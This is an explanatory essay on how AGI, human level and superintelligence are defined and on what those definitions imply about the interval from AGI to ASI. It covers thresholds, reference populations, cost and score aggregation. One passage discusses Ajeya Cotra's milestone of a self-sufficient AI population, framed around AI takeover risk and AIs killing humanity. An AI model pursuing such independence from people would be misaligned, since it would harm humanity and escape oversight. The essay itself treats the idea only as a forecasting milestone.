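# Defining AGI as human-level competence at every task, and what the definition implies about superintelligence

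## What AGI, human level and superintelligence mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches human competence across a broad range of cognitive tasks. Some definitions require this competence at most such tasks, and the strictest require it at every one. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that is far better than humans at virtually all tasks. Many forecasters expect AI to pass the human level soon after reaching it. Part of that expectation may follow from the definition of AGI alone, and the rest is a prediction about how AI research will go.

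### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland, which discusses the military effects of "advanced artificial general intelligence". Gubrud meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that can replace a person in almost any industrial or military operation. They had to be able to run a mine, fly an aircraft or plan a battle, but they did not have to be conscious or built like a brain.

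Gubrud already doubted that such machines would stay at the human level. He argued that a computer that reasons as well as a person does not tire, has ready access to databases, and can be copied without twenty years of schooling for each copy. He concluded, "Merely to reproduce human intelligence is thus probably to surpass human capability."

The phrase spread independently of Gubrud's paper. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Ben Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, and had no good title. "Real AI" seemed too controversial. Goertzel emailed friends for ideas, and his former employee Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview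 with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he said the name lacked pizazz.

The "general" in AGI meant the opposite of "narrow". Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that the term appealed to researchers who thought their field had become too focused on single tasks, such as the chess played by IBM's Deep Blue, and wanted to return to broadly capable, humanlike machines. Goertzel conceded that no real system would ever be totally general. People were the obvious example of a general enough intelligence, so the proposed tests for AGI were things people do. MIRI's *What is AGI?* lists tests such as making coffee in an unfamiliar house, taking a university degree, and doing the jobs that employers pay humans to do.

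Robots made slow progress on physical tasks such as making coffee. According to Mitchell, common definitions of AGI then stopped including such tasks. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later the ability to do whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

The modern term thus combines breadth with a level of skill, and a system can have one without the other. The science journalist George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, gives the example of a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models (AI systems trained to predict text) were general but barely articulate. Goertzel told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point" on the scale of skill, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google complained that many people now say AGI when they mean ASI.

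### Two thresholds for superintelligence

In a short essay titled *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) described superintelligence as a broadly intelligent machine that "vastly outperforms the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain". This definition compares the machine with the best individual in each field, but Bostrom did not quantify "vastly".

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), a Google DeepMind group that includes Legg, wanted more concrete markers to study what lies between the two levels. In *From AGI to ASI*, they use AGI for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first such system to be superhuman on many tasks, since current models already are. They use ASI for a system that reliably outperforms groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem.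 It should also be at least ten times as fast as the experts. With 20,000 experts, that means beating 200,000 person-years of skilled work in a year or less.

The imagined experts have only the technology of 2010. Without this limit, people could match any machine by building an ASI and handing it the problem. Genewein and colleagues also considered saying that ASI arrives when a large group of humans can no longer improve on what the system does alone. They decided against this, partly because it could set a much higher bar. Systems that are superhuman in only one domain, such as DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, do not qualify as ASI under any of these definitions.

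The DeepMind thresholds are far apart. An AI that matched but did not exceed human experts across a broad set of tasks would fall between the two, and Genewein and colleagues think it would arguably be a form of superintelligence too. Bostrom's superintelligence may also fall between them, because a machine that far outclassed the best individual in every field might still do worse than 20,000 of those individuals working together for a decade.

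The length of time from AGI to ASI therefore depends on how both terms are defined. Two forecasters could agree on every future event and still report different intervals, because one uses Bostrom's threshold for ASI and the other uses DeepMind's. The starting point can also vary, since Legg separates a minimal AGI, which can do what most people typically can, from a full AGI, which also covers exceptional human achievements.

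### Jagged profiles

Under these definitions, it is natural to think of capability as a single quantity that rises over time. Genewein and colleagues base this view on the Legg–Hutter score, a theoretical measure of intelligence that averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on simpler ones. AGI and ASI are then two regions on one continuous scale. They also note that a real system's abilities may be uneven when compared with human abilities task by task.

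An AI has a jagged profile when it is far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) traces the metaphor to a 2023 field experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied management consultants. AI substantially improved the consultants' performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar, a pattern they called a "jagged technological frontier".

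Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is a current example. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, describes asking it to find an unsolved empirical problem in his field, locate the data and write the paper. Fable chose to study whether lower registration fees produce real companies. It estimated that registrations rose by about 17 percent when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about 17 percent when the UK raised its fee from £12 to £50. Later records of business activity showed no comparable change, which suggests that many of the extra companies did little. On a first read, Mollick thought the paper was better than he expects from second-year doctoral students and would have taken people months.

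It was also 182 pages long, because the model had answered each criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. When Mollick asked for a website that would teach a famously hard literature course in a fun way, the first version was accurate but joyless, and the model did not notice the problem until he pointed it out. Mollick himself defines AGI as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer. He judges that Fable almost meets this standard but is still well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

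Models' weaknesses used to be easier to see. *IA resolve questões de nível PhD, mas erra ao ler um relógio* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame, cites a case from Stanford University's AI Index of April 2026 in which a leading model could solve graduate physics problems but read analogue clocks correctly only about half the time. Testing whether a model can read a clock is easier than scoring whether it knows when to shorten a paper. Strengths can also hide weaknesses, and *A Definition of AGI* (2025) calls this pattern "capability contortions". For example, a model that retrieves documents from an outside store may appear to have a better memory than it does.

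As MIRI pointed out, a person is mediocre or worse at most tasks and far above average at only a few. An AI's abilities are also uneven, but it is strong and weak at different tasks than a person is, so there may be no single moment when it "reaches human level".

### The train that does not stop

The best-known statement of the prediction is in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which compares AI progress to a railway journey. Bostrom writes that human-level machine intelligence is not the final destination, and that the next stop, superhuman intelligence, is only a short distance farther along the tracks. The train "might not pause or even decelerate at Humanville Station", and he thinks it likely to "swoosh right by". He then turns to the mathematician I. J. Good, who described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965.

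Bostrom used the train image again in a TED talk excerpted by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. In the talk, AI takes many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach a chimpanzee, and more again to reach the "village idiot", but "a few moments later" it is beyond the physicist Ed Witten. Bostrom makes a stronger claim in the talk than in the book, changing a train that "might not pause" to one that "doesn't stop" and adding the phrase "a few moments later".

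The passage in the book gives no figure for how much work separates human level from superintelligence, or for how fast that work would go. Little extra engineering may separate an average mind from a brilliant one, but that engineering could still be slow. Bostrom's 2009 essay is a little more definite. He expected the step from human level to superintelligence to be "much quicker" than the progress to human level. This is a relative claim, so a step of twenty years would fit it if reaching human level took eighty. He also described a scenario in which the step takes weeks or hours, and left room for a transition that is "more gradual and multi-polar".

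### Three claims inside "smooth transition"

Someone who predicts a smooth transition from AGI to ASI may be making any of three claims.

- No jump: progress is continuous. Developers release models one at a time, so in practice this means that systems of intermediate ability appear between AGI and ASI.
- No plateau: progress does not stall near the human level.
- Short interval: little time passes between AGI and ASI.

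Simple curves show that these are independent. Let capability be 1 at AGI and 10 at ASI, let *t* be years since AGI, and let "short" mean two years or less. On each curve, capability was already rising before it reached 1.

| Curve | Capability after *t* years | Time to ASI | No jump | No plateau | Short interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow climb | 1 + 0.3*t* | 30 years | holds | holds | fails |
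| Leap | 1 + *t* for six months, then 10 at once | 6 months | fails | holds | holds |
| Pause | 1 for a year, then 1 + 18(*t* − 1) | 18 months | holds | fails | holds |

The slow climb is smooth in the everyday sense, and society has thirty years to adjust. With the leap, society has six months and no system between 1.5 and 10 to learn from. On the third curve, AI doesn't improve for a year, so six months before ASI an observer might conclude that it had hit a ceiling.

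The scale from 1 to 10 is arbitrary, but the verdicts in the table do not depend on it. Stretching or compressing the scale would bend the straight line of the slow climb, but the leap would still have a gap, the pause would still have a flat year, and all the times would stay the same. Whether progress slows down does depend on the scale, because a curve that flattens on one measure of ability can steepen on another, so Bostrom's "pause" is a clearer prediction than his "decelerate".

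Experts have accepted some of these claims without the others. Bostrom reports small surveys that asked how soon superintelligence would follow a machine able to do most human professions as well as a typical person. The respondents' combined answer was a 10% chance within two years and 75% within thirty. Most of the probability fell between two and thirty years, which fits slow progress or a long pause. Bostrom thought an early arrival more likely than the respondents did. Genewein and colleagues consider a plateau at or near human intelligence unlikely, at least for large collectives of AI systems, but leave open whether the changes ahead will take months or decades.

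Takeoff is the passage through human level to superintelligence, and the words for its speed can mislead too. The *Superintelligence FAQ* illustrates a "moderate takeoff" with a story in which AI is still less intelligent than a smart adult in late 2065 and far smarter than Einstein in 2066. A "fast" takeoff takes days or weeks. Both count as short in the table above.

A reader who hears that AGI has arrived, and that superintelligence must be close behind, has two claims to check. The first requires deciding which people and tasks to use for the comparison, deciding how to combine uneven scores into one verdict, and testing the actual system. If the system does qualify as AGI, the reader can then consider the jump, the plateau and the interval separately, and ask whether each question can be answered from the definition alone or needs evidence about how AI progresses.

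## Choosing the humans and the tasks to compare with

Most definitions of AGI compare a machine with people, but many do not say which people. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) lists three company definitions. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman says AGI is often seen as the point where AI matches human performance at all tasks. Google DeepMind defines it as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, and OpenAI defines it as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In all three, the human standard could be the best person at each task, a random person, or an average over everybody.

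A company can exploit this vagueness. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper about how to settle claims of AGI, warns that a claimant can quietly pick a group of people its system beats, and can widen or narrow the list of tasks afterwards. The paper also gives the best defence of loose definitions, which is that if a system does expert-level work across a wide range of paid jobs, further argument about whether it is truly general can look like metaphysics.

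### Which people

Shane Legg sets the standard for AGI at what ordinary people can do. In Google DeepMind's podcast interview *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he calls an AI a minimal AGI if it "can at least do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do". He had used similar words earlier on the Dwarkesh Podcast. An AI below this standard still fails at things we expect people to do, so Legg thinks it is too early to put it in the same class as us. Many people would fail a much higher standard, although we normally credit people with general intelligence.

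Legg's full AGI can do everything that human cognition can achieve, including developing new theories in physics and composing great symphonies. He distinguishes it from an AI that can do what people typically do, because that AI may still lack whatever makes such extraordinary feats possible.

Comparison with the typical person is a poor test of specialised skills. Most adults cannot write a computer program, so a machine that programs badly is already above the median. Read literally, the median-human definition that Genewein and colleagues use could let a system pass at many specialised tasks it does badly. Legg's wording avoids this problem by also limiting the tasks to those that people can typically do, but that leaves out most professional work.

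Other definitions compare AI with more skilled people. *A Definition of AGI* uses a well-educated adult. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, uses the median person paid to do the task, so a translation program is compared with the median paid translator. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses the professional at the 90th percentile, judged by performance in 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists an even stricter standard, "top-human-expert-dominating AI", which matches or exceeds the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks.

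Comparing AGI with the median human can set a lower standard than comparing it with the median *skilled* human. The median skilled programmer, for example, is far better at programming than the median human. A 2023 Google DeepMind paper ranks AGI on five levels, and Genewein and colleagues equate their median-human AGI with the level called "Competent". But METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes the scale as running from unskilled humans at the bottom to 100% of skilled humans at the top, with the median skilled human in between.

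### Which tasks

Legg's definition covers only cognitive tasks, as do most recent definitions. Definitions based on work can also cover physical tasks. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Read literally, this includes plumbing and surgery, and leaves out mental activities that nobody pays for. The charter does not list the work or specify whether "most" refers to hours, jobs or money.

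OpenAI itself now relies less on the definition. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that AGI has a smaller place in the principles that Sam Altman published in April 2026. In September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". When they asked whether the company was formally declaring AGI, he said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a press report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that Brockman described the release without giving a particular definition or test.

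Some definitions are based on financial returns instead of tasks. METR mentions one that sets the threshold at $100 billion in profits. Legg objects to a similar but smaller test, in which an AI must turn a modest sum into a million dollars. A trading algorithm might pass that test without being able to do anything else.

In 2005, the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson proposed a broader standard, the employment test. To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes him as saying that the fraction of jobs they can do would measure progress. Nilsson first wrote as if the machines had to perform the jobs, but then required only the ability to automate them, partly because many present jobs will disappear, as making buggy whips did. MIRI suggested making the test practical by listing the economically important jobs and setting a vocational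 exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for a commercial driver's licence.

If AGI must be able to replace people in every job, an AI could fail to qualify for a reason that makes little difference. AI Impacts (2014), a research group that studies the future of AI, gives the example of waiters. If a few diners prefer a human waiter, AI cannot fully compete for the job.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, tried to deal with such cases in a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked respondents to ignore any advantage that comes from being human, as with jury service, and to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it.

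Other respondents were asked about the full automation of labour, which was defined almost the same way as HLMI but with "occupation" in place of "task". The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116. This gap is strange. An occupation is either a complex task or a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also found a gap of more than sixty years.

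Grace and colleagues do not know the cause. Before the question about all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job likely to be among the last automated. These concrete cases may have made full automation seem harder. Some respondents may also have thought of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Whatever the explanation, a date for "human-level AI" is hard to interpret without the exact question respondents answered.

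The abbreviation HLMI does not settle the matter, because forecasters have used it for at least four things:

- In an older expert survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, it means AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human.
- In Grace and colleagues' survey, it means machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers.
- In the 2019 survey, where the H stands for "human", it means machines that do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.
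- In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, it means AIs that are better than humans at every cognitive task.

The AI Futures Project's forecasters gave a median date of 2030 for their version, seventeen years before the date in Grace and colleagues' survey. But their version does not cover physical work and has no price requirement, so the two groups may disagree less than it appears.

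The 2019 wording also differs in requiring only that machines can do the tasks "collectively". A thousand programs, each with one skill, could meet it without any of them being general.

### Price and time

AI Impacts distinguishes AI that can do a person's work at any cost from AI that can do it for what a human would cost. An AI that does one person's job for ten billion dollars a year is human-level only in the first sense. That sense matters for how people will react to the AI and whether it might use illicit means to acquire resources. Jobs, economic growth, and whether legitimate AI development could speed itself up depend on AI doing the work at human cost. Someone who expects superintelligence soon after AGI because AI will take over AI research must therefore assume that the AI will be affordable as well as capable.

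The time between the two depends on how fast costs fall. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload would fall at least fourfold a year if trends in hardware and algorithms continue. At that rate, an AI that starts at 100 times the cost of a person would match the person's cost in about 3.3 years. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition allows up to five times the cost of human labour, a limit the same AI would reach in about 2.2 years. These figures are based only on running costs. AI Impacts warned that an early system might also be much slower than a person, which makes the delay hard to predict.

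Time can also be part of the definition. In the t-AGI framework, a system is a t-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts are given time *t* to do each task. A one-second AGI can recognise objects in a picture and judge whether a sentence is grammatical. A one-hour AGI can sit an exam, write a short article or learn the rules of a new game. A one-month AGI can supervise a large project or make a new scientific discovery. A one-year AGI can do practically everything, because longer projects can almost always be divided into shorter ones.

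The framework compares AIs with experts because most people have too little practice at coding or chess for "better than most humans" to mean much. It leaves out how much the AI costs to run, on the assumption that an AI that can do a task will usually need very little of the world's computing power to do it. The framework also covers groups, defining a (*t*, *n*)-AGI as one that beats any *n* people working together for time *t*. DeepMind's threshold for superintelligence is roughly a (10 years, 20,000)-AGI that also works ten times as fast as its rivals.

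METR's "time horizon" is a similar but narrower measure. It is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes human experts, that an AI completes at a given success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in May 2026 METR measured a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, at 80% success, for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This result does not qualify Mythos as a three-hour AGI, because the tasks were all in software and the model did not have to outperform most experts.

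### One imagined system under ten definitions

A hypothetical AI has no robot body. At everyday mental tasks, including learning a new card game, it does at least as well as a well-educated adult, but it cannot match the best physicists or composers. A third of all economically relevant tasks are physical, and it can do none of them. In every occupation, it beats the median paid worker on 92% of the non-physical tasks and the 90th-percentile professional on 70%. It beats most experts at most cognitive tasks when they have a day to do them, but loses when they have a month. It costs eight times as much as a person doing the same work.

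| Definition | People | Tasks | Price or time | The imagined system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg's minimal AGI | Typical person | Cognitive tasks people can typically do | Not stated | Passes |
| AGI in Genewein and colleagues | Median human | Most cognitive tasks | Not stated | Passes |
| AGI in *A Definition of AGI* | Well-educated adult | The range of human cognitive abilities | Not stated | Passes |
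| OpenAI's charter | Not stated | Most economically valuable work | Not stated | Depends on the people |
| t-AGI | Most experts | Most cognitive tasks | Experts have time *t* | Passes at one day, fails at one month |
| Nilsson's employment test | People in the jobs | Jobs people ordinarily do | Not stated | Fails on physical jobs |
| HLMI in *Forecasting AI Progress* | Median person paid to do the task | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | Not stated | Fails, with about 61% |
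| AGI in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey | 90th-percentile professional | At least 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | At most 5 times human cost | Fails on skill and price |
| HLMI in Grace and colleagues | Human workers | Every task | Cheaper than humans | Fails on physical tasks and price |
| Legg's full AGI | The whole human range | All of human cognition | Not stated | Fails on exceptional feats |

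Whether the system counts as AGI under OpenAI's charter depends on which humans it is compared with, and the charter doesn't specify them. Suppose every task has the same economic value. The system outperforms the median worker at 92% of two-thirds of the work, or about 61% of the total, so it meets the charter's requirement of "most" work. Compared with the 90th-percentile professional, it wins at about 47% of the total and falls short of that requirement.

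Even if cheaper computing made the system less expensive than a human worker, the system would still fail every definition that it fails now.

### Should people be able to pass?

A common objection to demanding definitions is that no human would meet them. MIRI conceded that the employment test is a little unfair because probably no one could pass vocational exams for a long list of jobs. But it argued that many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all of them, given a lifetime to train for each. An AGI with near-perfect memory and no need for sleep should be able to learn the jobs much faster.

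That reply works for jobs but not for genius, because "anything a human can do" includes what Einstein did, and no amount of training would get most people there. Critics say this standard for AGI sounds like the level of an ordinary person but requires abilities that almost nobody has. People may then think that human-level AI is far away because current systems fall short of a standard that they themselves would fail.

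Defenders of the high bar answer that the rare abilities are the ones that matter. Few people make scientific discoveries or invent technologies, but much of what people hope or fear from AGI depends on such work. Legg partly agrees. He says the typical person will not invent the successor to quantum theory, so minimal AGI would not necessarily revolutionise the world. He regards minimal AGI as a historical marker, the point when AI belongs in a similar category to human intelligence.

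Both sides have a good case, because they want the definition for different purposes. Legg's lower bar, minimal AGI, suits someone who wants to know whether a machine has the breadth of an ordinary mind. It is a weak basis for predicting superintelligence, because the typical person cannot do AI research. A full AGI could do that research by definition, since the best AI researchers are within the human range. The argument "this is AGI, so superintelligence is near" therefore goes wrong if the machine is only a minimal AGI and the prediction assumes a full one.

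Setting a higher bar for AGI also narrows the gap between AGI and superintelligence. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) argues that people have only a subset of the abilities an AGI would have, and that the gap between humans and AGI is far larger than the one between AGI and superintelligence. That second gap is smaller partly because this definition requires AGI to have abilities that people lack.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims that AGI is close, thinks Legg's standard is too low. In 2023 Legg defined AGI as better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks that people can typically do. He added that some people now wanted a standard most humans wouldn't meet, which he took as a sign of how much progress there had been. Marcus replied that people are bad at multi-digit arithmetic, and nobody would buy a calculator that was only better at it than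 the average person. He preferred his own earlier definition, which called for resourcefulness and reliability comparable to human intelligence or beyond it, and thought Legg was the one who had changed the standard.

Most of Marcus's examples do not show that Legg's definition set the bar too low. Marcus wrote that the machines of 2023 could not handle unusual situations on the road, answer questions about a new film, or follow the rules of chess after a short explanation. Typical people can do all of these, so a machine that couldn't would also have failed Legg's definition. The calculator is a better example, because there Marcus wants more than any person can deliver. That is reasonable to want from a product, but it is hard to see why a general intelligence must have it when people do not.

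### Are people general?

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, reject the comparison for a different reason. They argue that human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way. Evolution shaped people to survive in the physical world, so walking feels easy to us and chess feels hard, while the reverse is true for computers. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but a program that plays far better is not particularly difficult to write. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that our intelligence seems general to us because we cannot perceive our blind spots.

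Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would have to succeed in every computable environment. They consider the brain general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have little time, memory or data and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

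They propose a different goal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which is AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that people can do, and can also do tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns new tasks.

This is a fair criticism of the word "general", but it weakens the threshold less. An AI can match what people do whether or not anyone calls the human range general. Genewein and colleagues start from a measure that covers all computable tasks, but note that one could limit it to tasks of current and future human interest. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that "human-level" is a sociological comparison, with no formal meaning as a measure of generality. But researchers can make a sociological comparison carefully if they first choose the people and the tasks. Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence also requires someone to choose which humans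 the AI must exceed and which tasks are important.

A definition of generality can also leave people out. Under one definition collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), an agent is fully general only if it covers all tasks up to an equivalent level of difficulty, where difficulty depends on the resources a task needs. A weak agent could then be general if it could do every easy task. People probably could not meet this definition, since we fail at long calculations that a computer can do with very few resources.

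### Having skills and acquiring them

A list of tasks may also fail to capture intelligence. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) notes that a very large collection of narrow capabilities can come close to meeting a definition based on breadth while lacking whatever the definition was meant to capture. On a rival view, general intelligence is the ability to work out how to do something unfamiliar. Marcus likewise describes generality as the ability to cope with new things.

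Two AIs can score the same on a test of existing skills but differ in their ability to learn new ones. Suppose that both do equally well on today's office tasks, and a company then adopts an accounting system that neither has seen. One learns it within a week, as a new employee would, while the other needs its developers to train it again.

Goldfeder and colleagues think that definitions based on learning are easier to apply, because speed of learning gives them a clear measure. But someone must first decide what counts as learning. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* raises the question of whether it includes fine-tuning (further training on examples of the new task), or even full retraining. If retraining counts, the second AI in the example may also be a fast learner. The choice of people also matters, since almost anyone can learn a card game, but very few could use seed money to build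 a successful company in an unfamiliar industry.

Legg's definition can accommodate much of this criticism, because learning is something people typically do. In December 2025, he began a list of AI systems' weaknesses with their difficulty in learning new skills over an extended period, and pointed out that nobody expects a new employee to know the whole job on the first day. A task set that includes such learning is much harder to pass with ready-made skills alone.

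### Claims that AGI is here, and a different milestone

In a 2026 comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that current AI already has general intelligence. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego explains that they looked at three tiers of evidence rather than a single test. The lowest tier covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier includes gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They judged that the best language models had reached the first two tiers and that AGI does not require the third.

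The expert tier sets a very high human standard, since hardly anyone wins an olympiad gold medal, but its set of tasks is much less demanding. A model could win the medal and still be unable to learn a new job over several months, which Legg lists as an ordinary human ability. The evidence therefore better supports the claim that these models are intelligent across many fields than the claim that they match people at every cognitive task. *Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to the comment, criticizes Chen and colleagues for moving from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the two were the same.

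Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risk that AI systems could take over the world, argued in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 that Claude Opus 4.5, then a recent model, did not meet OpenAI's definition of AGI. She wrote that it could not yet do some useful things that people do, such as run a vending machine at a profit. But she also called "AGI" a vague term that "practically begs to be watered down", and said that she tries to avoid it.

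Cotra's alternative is a self-sufficient AI population, one that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The AIs would have to run the power stations, repair the buildings, mine quartz, make chips and operate the robots that do all this. Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. She expects many people who say we already have AGI to find this forecast crazy, and she counts that in favour of her alternative because it reveals a disagreement that the word "AGI" hides.

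Cotra's milestone suits her subject, since AIs that depended on people for electricity and chips would destroy themselves if they killed everyone. It is less useful for deciding whether an AI matches people at cognitive tasks. An AI could match them for years without reaching the milestone, because people were still building the power stations. The milestone may also have no clear date. Cotra expects a period when AIs do most of the research and many robots are at work, but nobody is sure whether the AIs could manage without the few people still involved.

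## Combining scores on many tasks into one verdict

Once an evaluator has chosen the people and the tasks and tested a system, someone has to turn a long list of scores into a yes or a no. Under a definition that requires competence at every task, the system passes if its lowest score reaches the human standard, regardless of its other scores.

This rule becomes harder to pass as the list grows, because an extra task can reduce the lowest score but never raise it. The rule also magnifies testing errors. Suppose a system is competent at all of 100 tasks, but each test has a 1% chance of wrongly failing it. The system then has only about a 37% chance of passing all 100.

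Evaluators could instead average the scores, which lets strong abilities make up for weak ones. They could also calculate the share of tasks on which the system reaches the standard. A system that passes 95% of the tasks would then get the same result whether it narrowly fails the others or cannot attempt them.

### A formula that covers the average and the lowest score

Let *s*₁ to *s*ₙ be the scores on *n* tasks, where 0 means no ability and 1 means the human standard. The generalised mean of the scores is

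M_p = ((1/n) Σ s_i^p)^(1/p)

The power mean raises each score to the power *p*, averages the results, and raises that average to the power 1/*p*. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores. When *p* is −1, it is the harmonic mean, and as *p* falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the lowest score.

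Lowering *p* gives low scores more influence. A system that scores 0.9 on one task and 0.1 on another has an average of 0.5, a geometric mean of 0.3, a harmonic mean of 0.18 and a lowest score of 0.1. A system that scores 0.5 on both tasks gets 0.5 for every value of *p*. The choice of rule therefore matters more when a system's scores vary widely across tasks.

### The AGI Score

The best-known attempt to put a number on AGI, *A Definition of AGI* (Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, October 2025), uses the ordinary average. It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human cognition. Psychologists built this theory over more than a century with factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory places general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities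 such as memory span at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests now follow it.

Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the theory into ten abilities, each weighted 10%. The table shows how OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) scored on each ability, out of 10 points.

| Ability | Example of a test | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Define a positive externality | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
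| Mathematics | Solve competition-level algebra problems | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern of shapes | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Answer questions about a film just shown | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after rotation | 0 | 4 |
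| Auditory processing | Judge whether two words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React quickly to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each ability has several parts, and the graders give credit in steps. On the shape puzzles, a system below the human median earns nothing, one between the 50th and 90th percentiles earns half the points, and one at the 90th percentile or above earns them all. The mathematics tests go up to multivariate calculus. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, so most people with a degree would probably fall short of it.

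Only a score of 100% counts as AGI. Each of the ten abilities is worth at most 10 points, so a system needs full marks on all of them. Requiring an average of 100% is therefore equivalent to requiring a lowest score of 100%.

Below 100% they can differ widely. A system could reach 90% with no long-term memory storage, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that it would suffer from a form of "amnesia". They compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, and they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. Even at 95%, a system might have only half marks on one ability. Adam Khoja, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, gives a 50% chance that a system will score at least 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030, a forecast he first made in Khoja and Hiscott's *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025). The first system to reach 95% may still not be an AGI by Hendrycks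 and colleagues' definition.

In August 2026, the *A Definition of AGI* website still listed scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 but no newer models.

### GPT-5 under stricter rules

GPT-5's average is 57%, but its lowest score is 0, because it earned nothing for long-term memory storage. Its geometric mean is also 0, because a geometric mean multiplies the scores together. GPT-4 also gets 0 on both measures, although GPT-5 did much better on six of the ten abilities. The lowest score can show whether a system is competent at everything, but it is a poor measure of progress.

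In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) proposes a measure between these extremes. Fourati argues that general intelligence requires balanced competence, because human abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, for example, and learning needs durable long-term memory. The measure averages the generalised mean over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. GPT-5 gets 58% at *p* = 1, 50% at 0.5, 16% at 0 and almost nothing at −0.5 and −1. Its overall score is 24%, compared with 7% for GPT-4.

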